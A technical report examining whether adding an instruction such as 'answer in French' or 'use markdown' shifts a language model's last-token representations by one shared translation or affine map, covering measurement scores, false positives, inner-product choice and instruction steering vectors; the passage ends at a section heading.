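# Whether a change of style or language shifts a language model's representation of every prompt in the same linear way

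## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model represents a prompt as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes with them. Changing the prompt's wording changes the vectors. Researchers have asked whether a change that people can describe in one phrase, such as a switch to French, also has one simple description in terms of the vectors.

A base prompt is a request before anyone alters it, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", an example from *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024). A prompt transformation is a fixed change made to many base prompts, such as adding "answer in French", "use markdown" (a light markup for headings and bullet points) or "be concise". The same additions work for a request for an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency. The shift is the transformed prompt's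 vector minus the base prompt's vector. The question is whether "answer in French" shifts the Messi prompt in the same way as the Van Buren prompt and every other prompt.

In symbols, let x be a base prompt, T(x) the transformed prompt, and h(x) the vector that represents x. The question is whether one map f, from some simple class of maps, satisfies

f(h(x)) ≈ h(T(x)) for all base prompts x.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) ask nearly the same question in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They call a map global if its parameters are the same for every input, and contrast it with input-conditioned rules, whose direction or strength varies with the input.

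The claim requires the same map f to work for all prompts. Some vector always joins the two representations of any single prompt, so the existence of a shift is not a finding. The map must also come from a simple class. Otherwise, as long as no two base prompts share a vector, a lookup table that lists each base vector beside its transformed partner would count as f, and it would reveal nothing about the model. Each transformation has its own f, since nobody expects French and markdown to move a prompt in the same direction.

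### Where the vector comes from

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an embedding) for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as repeated addition. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total, which the paper calls the residual stream, is the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

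The layers contain feed-forward networks, which work on each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. The words "answer in French" can therefore affect the vector at another position only through attention. In the usual left-to-right model, only the last position of the prompt can receive information from the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from there. Both Stolfo's group and Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore take h(x) to be the last-token state, which is the residual-stream vector at the final input token at a chosen layer.

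Chat models usually end every user message with the same marker. If both versions of a prompt end in that marker, their last-token states start out equal, apart from any positional encoding, and every later difference between them comes from information that attention brought in from earlier tokens.

Some studies instead compute h by averaging over all token positions, and others take it from embedding models, which output one vector for a whole text and are used mainly for search and comparison. A shift that is shared under one choice of h is not necessarily shared under another.

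### Adding an instruction and rewriting the prompt

One way to bring French into the Messi prompt is to add "answer in French" to the English request. Another is to translate the request itself, as in "Donne quelques faits sur Lionel Messi". Both will probably get an answer in French, but they are different transformations, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

When someone adds an instruction, the original words remain in the prompt, so the model processes the same English request plus a constraint on the answer. Stolfo and colleagues define an instruction this way, as a self-contained constraint that a user can impose on many different base queries. They group requests for an output language with formatting requests because both change the surface of the answer but not its content. Length fits this description less well, since a concise answer about Messi has to leave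 some facts out.

Rewriting a prompt changes most or all of its tokens. A shared shift would then be more surprising, because the model starts from different embeddings in the two versions and would have to produce vectors that differ by the same simple rule for every topic. Changes of register or grammatical form also count as rewriting.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte use a variant of the added instruction in which they hold a text or image fixed and change the question about it, for example from "Are there people?" to "How many people?". Both versions include an instruction, so their maps run from one instruction to another.

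### Four classes of map

"The same linear way" can mean several things, some much stricter than others. The table lists these meanings from strictest to loosest, with the number of parameters a researcher has to fit for each. In the table, h is the base representation, and the counts are for an h with 4,096 entries, a common width for mid-sized models.

| Class | Formula | Numbers to fit | What it preserves among the prompts |
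|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | h + b | 4,096 | all distances |
| Rigid map | cQh + b | about 8.4 million | distances, up to one common scale factor |
| Affine map | Mh + b | about 16.8 million | straight lines and midpoints |
| Nonlinear map | any other rule, such as a small neural network | no fixed number | nothing in general |

Here b is a fixed vector, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, and M is any fixed matrix. Each class contains the one above it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit all four classes and an intermediate one that rotates the vectors and then stretches each axis by its own factor.

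A translation shifts every prompt's representation by the same vector b. "Answer in French" would then move the Messi prompt, the Van Buren prompt and every other prompt by b, so their positions relative to one another would stay the same. A rigid map can also rotate, reflect or uniformly scale the whole arrangement. An affine map can shrink the differences between topics while widening those between, say, formal and casual requests, so the transformed prompts may have quite different neighbours from the base prompts.

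In mathematics, a linear map L must send the zero vector to itself, since L(0) = L(0·v) = 0·L(v) = 0. A translation sends zero to b, so a constant shift, the simplest version of the claim, is not strictly linear unless b is zero. People who speak of a "linear operator" in this debate usually mean an affine map, Mh + b. Researchers who study how models store facts use the word the same way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that model the step from a country to its capital as Wh + b and call the relation linear. The difference is mostly one of vocabulary, because adding an extra entry, fixed at 1, to every vector lets one larger matrix replace both M and b.

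The distinction between a translation and the looser maps has more practical weight, because it changes what the shifts should look like. Under an affine map the shift is

(Mh + b) − h = (M − I)h + b,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Unless M equals I, the shift depends on the base prompt. Suppose that two base prompts sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the transformation doubles both. The shifts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles to each other, although one very simple rule accounts for both. Disagreement among the shifts therefore refutes the translation version of the claim and leaves the affine version standing.

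The loosest version of the claim, that some affine map fits, also has a problem, because a good fit does not by itself show that the model keeps content and style apart. If M is the zero matrix, the map sends every base prompt to the single point b. That map would fit perfectly if "answer in French" erased the topic from the vector and left only the instruction, so one has to look at M as well as the fit. A map with 16.8 million free parameters can also fit a few hundred prompts just because it is so flexible, so only its performance on prompts left out of the fitting counts as evidence.

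### From word analogies to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a change of meaning might correspond to a fixed vector is older than large language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported regularities of this kind in word vectors, the best known being that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The standard test took the form of an analogy. To find the partner of "scream" given the pair "debug" and "debugging", one computes

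debugging − debug + scream

and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, which means the smallest angle with it. If the answer is "screaming", the test scores a success.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found a flaw in this test. Most studies barred the three input words from being chosen as the answer. When he allowed them, the nearest word was the starting word ("scream" in this example) in 93% of cases, because the offset was often too small to bring another word closer. He also tried baselines that ignored the offset. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word gave the right answer 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction to the offset still gave it 45% of the time. The full method beat the baselines in every category, though by very uneven margins, so some of its success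 came from the offset. But a good share of it came from words like "banana" and "bananas" already lying close together. Tests on prompts can mislead in the same way, because a prompt and its transformed version often lie close together too.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, distinguished two properties that the standard analogy test conflates. The first is that countries as a group may lie in one region and capitals in another, in which case even a mismatched pair such as France and London gives an offset in roughly the usual direction. The second, stronger property is a regular transformation between correctly matched pairs, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing. They concluded that the test is flawed but that several popular word embeddings do encode regularities. The same distinction applies here, because prompts with "answer in French" may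 form a cluster well away from prompts without it, and that alone would make the shifts look alike. The claim about a shared map concerns matched pairs, so the map has to take the Messi prompt close to its own French version, and closer to that than to the French version of the Van Buren prompt.

In the 2020s researchers generalised the idea as the "linear representation hypothesis", usually defined as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in their vector space. Lee and colleagues trace the current use of the phrase to a 2022 paper on toy models. They count 2 new papers with the term that year and 447 in 2025.

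*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims. One claim treats a feature as a displacement, a vector that separates matched pairs. Another treats a feature as something that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's vectors, can detect. The second claim is much weaker for this report's purposes. A probe can separate prompts with a French instruction from prompts without one as long as the two groups lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, even if each prompt crosses the boundary in its own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) similarly distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which concerns whether the next layer can recover a feature linearly. The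 claim about prompt transformations is a claim about displacements, so a successful probe does not establish it.

Yao and colleagues note that if all prompts have the same shift, they still do after an invertible affine change of coordinates, but the change can alter the lengths of shifts and the angles between shifts that differ. "All prompts have the same shift" is therefore a more robust claim than "the shifts have an average cosine of 0.8", which also depends on the choice of geometry.

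### What a testable version has to name

Lee and colleagues ask whether the linear representation hypothesis is really a hypothesis. The strong form, that networks represent all features as directions, is testable and probably false, since studies have found days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, can't be refuted by a counterexample, because a defender can always reply that the claim didn't cover that feature. They propose stating each claim about one model, one location inside it, one feature and one distribution of inputs, and specifying how error is measured and how much is allowed.

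The way a feature is defined can greatly affect how well a linear probe detects it. One team trained linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes for black and white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" in the same model reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The dataset can matter as much. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

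Prompt transformations fit this scheme fairly easily, since Lee and colleagues allow the target of the linear prediction to be a vector, and here the target is h(T(x)). A testable claim would be that in Phi-3 Mini, over a stated collection of everyday requests, one translation predicts the effect of "ensuring the output is valid JSON" on the last-token state of layer 18 to within a stated error. This claim is less general than one about every prompt because it concerns an average over a collection, but no experiment could establish more.

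The survey also separates the formation of a representation from its use. The first concerns whether the linear pattern is there, the second whether the model's later computation relies on it. To test use, researchers alter the vector during a run and watch the output. Stolfo and colleagues, for instance, average the shifts for an instruction over N base queries,

v = (1/N) Σ [h(T(xᵢ)) − h(xᵢ)],

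rescale the result, and add it to the model's vectors while it answers a request that lacks the instruction. A vector used like this is a steering vector. If the output changes as intended, the average shift has some causal force. But an average exists however much the individual shifts disagree, so successful steering does not show that all prompts moved alike.

### What the claim would exclude

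The translation version is easy to falsify. No single vector b could describe the shift if "use markdown" moved requests for lists a long way and requests for poems hardly at all, or if a French instruction moved prompts about football and prompts about tax law in different directions.

The affine version allows both cases if the shift varies in proportion to something already in the base vector, but it excludes switches and thresholds. Suppose one entry of the vector tracked the expected answer length, and "be concise" capped it at 100 words. Three base prompts that differ only in this entry, at 20, 100 and 180 words, would end up at 20, 100 and 100. An affine map preserves midpoints, so if it placed the outer two prompts correctly, it would have to place the middle one at 60. No choice of M and b fits all three, and a nonlinear map would do better on new prompts.

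Neither version of the claim requires the model as a whole to be linear, and it isn't. The map may change from layer to layer, and several mechanisms inside the network could produce the same constant shift. Even if "answer in French" and "be concise" each produce a constant shift, their combined effect may differ from the sum of the two, because a prompt that already contains one instruction may lie outside the collection on which the other was tested.

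## How to measure whether shifts agree

To test the claim, a researcher collects pairs of prompts, chooses a layer and a token position, computes the shifts, and scores how well they agree. The researcher then fits the looser maps, tests every map on prompts left out of the fitting, and puts the predicted vectors into the running model. Most of the arithmetic is simple, but the test is difficult because several causes unrelated to the claim also make shifts look alike.

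### From pairs to shifts

The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the transformation. An added instruction should therefore use the same words in the same place every time. Rewriting is harder to control, since a translator may also change the tone or drop a detail. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, wanted pairs of contexts that changed only one property of the expected next word, such as its language. They judged such pairs difficult to find and worked mainly with pairs of single words.

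The base prompts also need variety. In a repetitive collection, the held-out prompts are almost copies of the ones used for fitting, so success on them is weak evidence. One of the collections that Cheng and Kriegeskorte built holds 1,920 machine-written stories about eight emotions and eight topics. By default, the generator tended to name joyful characters Maya and angry ones Marcus, so they supplied 100 names and 120 scenarios and capped how often each could recur. Another of their collections renders each passage in six styles. In a collection like this, all six versions of a passage should go on the same side of the split between fitting and held-out prompts.

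The choice of layer and position can rule out an accurate map f before any fitting starts. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) studied how changing an object's hue moves the vectors inside image models, and gives a general condition for a map to exist. If two inputs have the same vector, their transformed versions must also have the same vector. Otherwise no f, linear or not, can be right about both. Suppose that at some early layer the last-token state is the same for every request for facts about a person, but the state for the French version depends on the person. Then f would have to map one base vector to many different vectors.

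Researchers usually repeat the measurement at every layer. If they report only the best layer, they should choose it using one set of prompts and score it on another.

### Three scores

Let dᵢ = h(T(xᵢ)) − h(xᵢ) be the shift of prompt i, and let d̄ be the mean of all N shifts. The pairwise cosine compares two shifts directly:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (|dᵢ| |dⱼ|).

The cosine between two shifts is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Averaging it over all pairs of different prompts gives one score for the whole collection. Another score of directional agreement is the average of cos(dᵢ, d̄), the cosine between each prompt's shift dᵢ and the mean shift d̄. Steering researchers also use this score to predict which steering vectors will work. Neither score depends on the shifts' lengths. For example, the shifts (1, 0) and (3, 0) have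 a cosine of 1, although the second is three times as long.

The explained share, R², does take length into account, and it applies to any map f:

R² = 1 − Σ|h(T(xᵢ)) − f(h(xᵢ))|² / Σ|dᵢ|².

In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's definition of R², the denominator is the squared error from leaving every base vector unchanged. Making no change therefore scores 0, a perfect map scores 1, and a map that does worse than no change scores below 0.

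For a translation, f(h) = h + b, and the numerator becomes Σ|dᵢ − b|². The b that makes this smallest is the mean shift d̄. Since the shifts sum to N d̄,

Σ|dᵢ − d̄|² = Σ|dᵢ|² − 2 d̄·Σdᵢ + N|d̄|² = Σ|dᵢ|² − N|d̄|².

Dividing by Σ|dᵢ|² and subtracting from 1 gives

R² = N|d̄|² / Σ|dᵢ|² = |d̄|² / (mean of |dᵢ|²).

On the prompts used for fitting, the fraction of the shifts' squared length that a translation explains is the squared length of the mean shift divided by the mean squared length of the shifts. This fraction is 1 if the shifts are identical and 0 if they cancel out. For the shifts (1, 0) and (3, 0), it is 4/5. Prompts with long shifts affect this fraction more than prompts with short ones.

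When all the shifts have the same length, the average cosine to the mean is exactly √R², and for a large collection the average pairwise cosine is close to R². A researcher could therefore report 0.80 or 0.64 for the same set of shifts, depending on the score used. Readers can compare numbers from different studies only after converting them to the same score.

### Four prompts on a plane

The explained share can be close to 100% even when a transformation does more than translate the prompts. Suppose four base prompts are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a transformation halves the second coordinate and adds (3, 0). The prompts move to (4, 0), (3, 0.5), (2, 0) and (3, −0.5), so the shifts are (3, 0), (3, −0.5), (3, 0) and (3, 0.5). The mean shift is (3, 0), which has squared length 9, and the squared lengths of the four shifts add up to 36.5. A translation therefore explains 4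 × 9 / 36.5, or 98.6%.

The distances between the prompts have nevertheless changed. The prompts that started at (0, 1) and (0, −1) were 2 apart, and each was the farthest prompt from the other. They are now 1 apart, and each is the other's nearest neighbour.

Suppose that a different transformation rotates the same four base prompts by 90 degrees and adds (3, 0). They land at (3, 1), (2, 0), (3, −1) and (4, 0). The mean shift is again (3, 0), but the squared lengths of the shifts are 5, 5, 17 and 17, for a total of 44. A translation explains 36/44, or 81.8%, of this total, although the transformation leaves every distance between prompts unchanged.

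The translation score is therefore higher for the transformation that rearranged the prompts than for the one that kept their arrangement. Both scores are high mainly because the common displacement of 3 is large compared with the distances among the prompts. If topics lie close together and the instruction moves them all a long way in the same direction, a translation will explain nearly all of the change, and any change in the topics' positions relative to one another will affect only the last percent or two of the score.

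The table adds the other maps, each fitted to the same four prompts.

| Map | Second coordinate halved | Rotated by 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every vector unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Send every prompt to the mean transformed vector | 93.2% | 90.9% |
| Best translation | 98.6% | 81.8% |
| Best rigid map | 99.3% | 100% |
| Best affine map | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the topic-erasing map, which has M equal to zero and so gives the same output for every prompt. It explains more than 90% in both cases, and under the rotation it explains more than the translation does. A translation that scores 90% on R² measured from the unchanged vector could therefore explain less than the topic-erasing map, so a study should report that map's score as well.

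### Fitting looser maps

A translation needs only the difference between two means. For a rigid map, the orthogonal Procrustes method, a standard piece of matrix algebra, finds the rotation or reflection that best lines up the two sets of vectors once each has its own mean subtracted. For an affine map, Cheng and Kriegeskorte use ridge regression. Write uᵢ and vᵢ for the base and transformed vectors minus their means. Ridge regression picks the matrix M that minimises

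Σ|vᵢ − M uᵢ|² + λ|M|²,

where |M|² is the sum of the squares of M's entries and λ, which they set to 1, determines how heavily large entries count against the fit.

The affine score can be worthless without held-out prompts. A matrix can send up to 4,096 linearly independent vectors of length 4,096 to any targets. With 1,000 prompts in a model of that width, some M therefore has zero error and an R² of 100%, even if the researcher has shuffled the targets or replaced them with random numbers. Yao and colleagues point out the same problem in comparisons between two models, where a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes cannot tell the representations apart if there are at least as many dimensions as inputs.

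Cheng and Kriegeskorte used 1,000 to 1,920 texts or images per collection and models including Llama 3 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the collection into five parts, fitting on four, scoring on the fifth, and repeating until every part has been scored.

As the penalty weight λ grows, M shrinks towards zero and the prediction for every prompt approaches the mean transformed vector, which erases the topic. With fewer prompts than dimensions, M also discards every part of a new prompt's centred vector that lies outside the span of the training vectors. An affine fit can therefore score worse than a translation on held-out prompts, even though translations are a special case of affine maps, so a low affine score in a small sample is weak evidence against the affine version of the claim. A penalty of λ|M − I|² would be fairer,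 since the fit would then approach a translation as λ grows.

### False positives and how to rule them out

The simplest source of error is omitting an identity baseline, the score obtained by using the original vector h(x) as the prediction. A cosine of 0.98 between the predicted vector h(x) + b and the true vector h(T(x)) is only a small improvement if h(x) alone has a cosine of 0.97 with the target. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how far a change of question moves the last-token state. The squared distance was between 0.01% and 1% of the squared length of the original vectors in early layers, and it reached 10% to 100% near the top. In an early layer, then, an unchanged copy of the original vector is already within 1% of the target by this measure. Scoring predictions against the unchanged copy, as R² does, corrects for this. Sun made this comparison with images and found that the predictions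 missed the true vectors by only 0.17–0.40%, while copying the original vector gave an error more than ten times as large.

The cosine to the mean is biased upward because the mean usually includes the shift being scored. If N shifts have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, their mean has length 1/√N, and each shift has a cosine of 1/√N with it. Twenty-five such shifts score 0.2 and four score 0.5, even though they have nothing in common. Leaving prompt i out of the mean used to score it fixes this. In this example, the cosine is then 0, as it should be, and the leave-one-out R² is −1/(N − 1).

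The final token can also produce agreement by itself. Suppose that every base prompt ends in a question mark and every transformed prompt ends in "French". Before the first layer, and apart from any positional encoding, every shift is the embedding of "French" minus the embedding of "?", so the average cosine is 1 and R² is 100%. A network with random weights would get the same scores. Since later layers add to the residual stream, some of this constant difference may last well into the model. Chat formatting removes this problem by ending both prompts in the same marker, but the shifts can still agree when the final position lacks information about the topic. If attention at some layer has brought the instruction there but hardly any information about the topic, all the base vectors nearly coincide and so do all the transformed ones, which makes the shifts nearly identical.

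Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the agreement comes from the inputs and the architecture. They accounted for a good deal of it in Sun's image models. An untrained network scored 0.976 on one measure of how regularly the vectors were organised by hue, while a trained network scored 0.868.

Even with matching final tokens, adding any text at all makes the prompt longer and puts the last token in a different position. The control is an irrelevant instruction of equal length in the same place. "Answer when ready" has as many words as "answer in French" and should hardly alter the reply. If its shifts agree with one another as closely as the French ones do, agreement among the French shifts is not specific to French. A researcher can also take the prompt with the irrelevant instruction as the base and compute

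h(x + "answer in French") − h(x + "answer when ready"),

so that whatever the two additions have in common cancels out. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did use irrelevant questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", but only as starting points for a move to a relevant question. Those pairs cannot show how much agreement would arise between two prompts that both have nothing to do with the task.

A researcher can use mismatched pairs to test for the clustering problem that Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found in word analogies. The researcher pairs the Messi prompt with the French version of the Van Buren prompt, mismatches every other prompt in the collection the same way, and scores the result. Mismatching changes only the spread around the mean shift. The mean shift stays the same because it is the average of the transformed vectors minus the average of the base vectors, which does not depend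 on the pairing.

In the example on the plane, much of the score remains when the pairs are shuffled. For the halving transformation, averaging over all possible pairings raises the total squared length of the shifts from 36.5 to 42.5. The translation still explains 36/42.5, or 84.7%, so only the difference between that and the 98.6% for the correct pairs depends on matching them correctly. For the rotation, the average over all pairings is 44, the same as for the correct pairs, so the translation's score of 81.8% comes entirely from the distance between the two clusters. A rotation fitted to the correct pairs, by contrast, explains 100%.

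A map that predicts held-out prompts from the same collection may still depend on the wording of the instruction or work only for one kind of content. To check the first possibility, Cheng and Kriegeskorte wrote three paraphrases of the target question, fitted maps to each paraphrase, and scored them against the vectors for the original wording. Similarly, a map fitted to "reply in French, please" should predict the effect of "answer in French". To check the second, they fitted maps on one dataset and applied them to another, for instance fitting on passages in different writing styles and testing on emotional stories. For added instructions, a comparable test would fit on requests about famous people and score on requests about cooking and tax law. Testing on different content comes closest to testing the claim about every prompt, though it still covers only the topics chosen for the test.

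### Putting the predicted vector into the model

A map can get a good geometric score on vectors and still miss what the later layers depend on. In an extreme case, Sun found that a randomly chosen rotation could score higher against a true change of hue than a correctly fitted map, even though the rotation completely destroyed the network's later behaviour. Measuring agreement therefore also requires checking the network's output.

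In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's version of this check, the model reads the base prompt, and at one layer they replace the last-token state h(x) with the prediction f(h(x)). The model then generates up to 50 tokens. They compare the result with a reference run in which they insert the true transformed vector h(T(x)) at the same place. The reference run is necessary because the other token positions still hold vectors computed from the base prompt, so even a perfect f may not turn the answer fully into French. It shows how much a change at one position and one layer can achieve.

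They also score relevance and accuracy separately. An answer to a counting question is relevant if it addresses the number and accurate if the number is right. For "answer in French", the analogous scores would measure whether the reply is in French and whether it still answers the question about Messi.

For the second score, a reply on the right topic doesn't show that f preserved the topic, because later layers can still get "Lionel Messi" from the earlier positions through attention after the replacement. One way to check is to insert the mean transformed vector for every prompt, since that vector contains nothing specific to Messi. If this also produces a French answer about Messi, the topic must have come from elsewhere in the prompt. For the first score, a random vector of the same length as the mean shift serves as a control, because a large enough disturbance of any kind can change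 the output.

### Why angles depend on the inner product

Cosines and lengths both rest on the ordinary dot product, and Park, Choe and Veitch argue that training gives no reason to prefer it. Their argument concerns the end of the model. There the context x has a vector λ(x), each word y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y), and the model computes

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

Multiplying every word vector γ(y) by any invertible matrix A, and every context vector λ(x) by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the products λ(x)·γ(y) unchanged, and therefore all the probabilities. Training adjusts the model only through those probabilities, so it cannot favour the original vectors over the transformed ones.

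Rescaling the vectors can change the angles between shifts without changing the model's answer to any prompt. Suppose two prompts have the shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, and a translation explains 50%. If we multiply the first coordinate of every context vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every word vector by 3, the shifts become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine rises to 0.8, and the translation explains 90%.

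To choose among the possible inner products, Park and colleagues add a requirement about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English-to-French and male-to-female qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, since a word can't make both changes at once. A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are at right angles. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. These conditions narrow the choice without settling it, and from what remains they pick

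⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using this product amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

This formula applies to word vectors. For shifts of the context vector, the corresponding product is dᵢᵀ Cov(γ) dⱼ. Each shift raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others, and the cosine computed from this product is the correlation between the two lists of score changes across the vocabulary. Two prompts then agree if "answer in French" raises and lowers the scores of the same words for both. This cosine does not depend on A.

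Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Four of these were language changes (English to French, French to German, French to Spanish and German to Spanish), represented by words and their translations. The researchers projected each word pair's difference onto the mean difference for the concept's other pairs, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. For every concept except the one linking things to their parts, the true pairs aligned with the mean much better than random pairs did. This rules out two of the false positives above. It also shows that the differences have a common component, but not that this component makes up most of each difference, as the translation version of the claim requires. The test used single words at the model's output, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where most studies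 of prompts take their vectors, to future work.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, repeated the analysis on three newer models with all 28 pairings of eight Germanic and Romance languages. Most language changes again lined up far better than random word pairs, though changes between close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish lined up more weakly. The directions for pairings with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular to each other. Pairings that share a language overlap trivially. English-to-French and English-to-German both subtract the English vector, so their cosine would be 1/2 even if the three languages' vectors were equally long and mutually perpendicular. The same effect arises when comparing the shifts for "answer in French" and "answer in German" on the same base prompts.

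Right angles between shifts are weak evidence that the shifts are independent. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64, and whitening pushes real vectors towards the same near-orthogonality. Marinov and colleagues accept this point and base their argument on the exceptions, which follow known similarities between languages. A high cosine among the shifts for one transformation is harder to get by chance, so this criticism weakens claims of independence more than claims of agreement.

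Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about representations should specify which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription, and should stay true under all of them. These changes form a mathematical group, meaning that they can be combined and undone. They treat failing to specify an inner product as one case of failing to specify this group. Cosines and the share explained by a translation are preserved only under rotations, reflections, translations and uniform rescaling, whereas exact equality of shifts is preserved under a wider set of changes. A ridge fit with a fixed λ is not preserved even under uniform rescaling, because the penalty has less effect when the vectors are longer. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, so λ = 1 has less effect in late layers than in early ones.

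The group of transformations that leave the model's outputs unchanged also depends on where in the model one takes the vectors. Inside an attention head, the model takes dot products of query and key vectors, so an engineer could stretch all the queries along one direction and shrink all the keys along it by the same factor without altering any output. Cosines between keys are therefore arbitrary. This change does not affect the residual stream, so this particular argument does not count against cosines between last-token states.

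Training produces a single set of weights, and Yao and colleagues agree that angles measured in those weights are facts about them. But they add that any broader claim requires showing that the angles stay the same across separate training runs. Few researchers can retrain a large model to check this. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, look instead for a geometry in how the model uses its vectors. In information geometry, the length of a small step measures how much it changes the output probabilities. For the softmax formula above, this again leads to a covariance of the word vectors, but with each word weighted by its current probability. These probabilities differ from prompt to prompt, so the same vector b can be a large step for the Messi prompt and a small one for the Van Buren prompt.

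## Adding an instruction on format, length or output language

The Messi example comes from the experiment closest to the question. In October 2024 Stolfo and colleagues measured last-token shifts in four small chat models: Phi-3 Mini, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. They used 12 format instructions, including JSON, lowercase, bullet points and a ban on commas, and 19 output languages, including German, Hindi and Urdu but not French.

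### Building an instruction vector

The prompts come from IFEval, a public test whose instructions a short program can check, for example by searching the answer for commas. Stolfo's group used GPT-4o to strip the instructions from these prompts and then add every format instruction to every resulting base prompt, which produced about 450 pairs per instruction. GPT-4o worked each instruction into the request, and both the wording and the content varied. One bullet-point prompt specifies exactly three points, for instance, and another exactly six. This variation makes the shifts less likely to agree, but any agreement that remains can't come from a fixed string of words. Both versions of a prompt also end in the same chat marker, so a difference in the final token can't explain the agreement either.

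To steer, they divide the average shift v by its length, which gives a vector u of length 1, and add a multiple of u at every token position of one chosen layer. For format and language instructions, the multiple depends on the vector h that they are changing:

c = z̄ − h·u,

where z̄ is the average of h(T(x))·u over the prompts with the instruction. The product h·u measures how far h already extends along u, so c makes up the difference from the level typical of prompts with the instruction. The steered vector is then

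h + (z̄ − h·u)u = (I − uuᵀ)h + z̄u.

This map is affine, with M = I − uuᵀ, but it is not a translation, because it can move different prompts by different amounts. It sets the component along u to z̄ for every prompt and leaves the components orthogonal to u unchanged. If u is (1, 0) and z̄ is 5, the vectors (1, 2) and (3, −1) become (5, 2) and (5, −1), so the first moves by 4 and the second by 2. At the last input token, the average of c over the base prompts is v·u, which is the length of v, so the average push equals the average shift. For prompts that already contain the instruction, c averages zero at that token.

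### What the shifts look like

Stolfo's group examined the geometry only in Phi-3. They compared last-token states by cosine similarity for three kinds of pair: the same base prompt with and without the instruction, different base prompts with the same instruction, and different base prompts with no instruction. When the instruction was to wrap the answer in quotation marks, the states of different prompts were clearly more similar with the instruction than without it. When the instruction was to answer in Urdu, the states of different prompts with the instruction were even more similar than those of the same prompt with and without it.

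These cosines compare states, but the claim is about shifts. Suppose two base prompts have states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an instruction moves both to (1, 1). The cosine between the states rises from 0 to 1, yet the shifts, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are at right angles. The Urdu result does show that the instruction has a large effect on the last-token state compared with the topic. A large shift shared by all the prompts would produce this pattern, but so would an instruction that removed all information about the topic from the state.

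In a second analysis, Stolfo and colleagues plotted the shifts themselves at layer 20. They used t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The shifts for "no commas", lowercase, JSON, quotation marks and a title in angle brackets formed separate clusters. Those for "write in all capitals" and "put some words in capitals" lay near each other, as expected from their similar meanings.

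The shifts for two other instructions scattered. One requires a closing sentence that differs from prompt to prompt. The other requires one of three set replies, such as "My answer is yes", so the right output depends on the question. A cluster in a t-SNE plot means that the shifts for one instruction resemble each other more than they resemble those for other instructions. The plot doesn't give a cosine or an explained share, because t-SNE distorts distances and angles.

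The group also multiplied each average vector by the model's output matrix to find which tokens the vector would make more likely if it reached the end of the network unchanged. The JSON vector promoted opening brackets and the word "json", and the vector for highlighting text promoted asterisks. The lowercase vector promoted "lower" and "lowest", which relate to the instruction's subject, although thousands of other words are also lowercase. The average shift is therefore partly specific to each instruction, though in some cases it may reflect the instruction's subject more than its effect on the answer.

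Stolfo and colleagues do not report the average cosine among the shifts or the share of the shifts that a translation explains. They also did not fit a rigid map or a general affine map, or score predicted vectors against the true ones on held-out prompts. Their geometric evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that many instructions leave a recognisable common trace in the last-token state.

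### Steering without the written instruction

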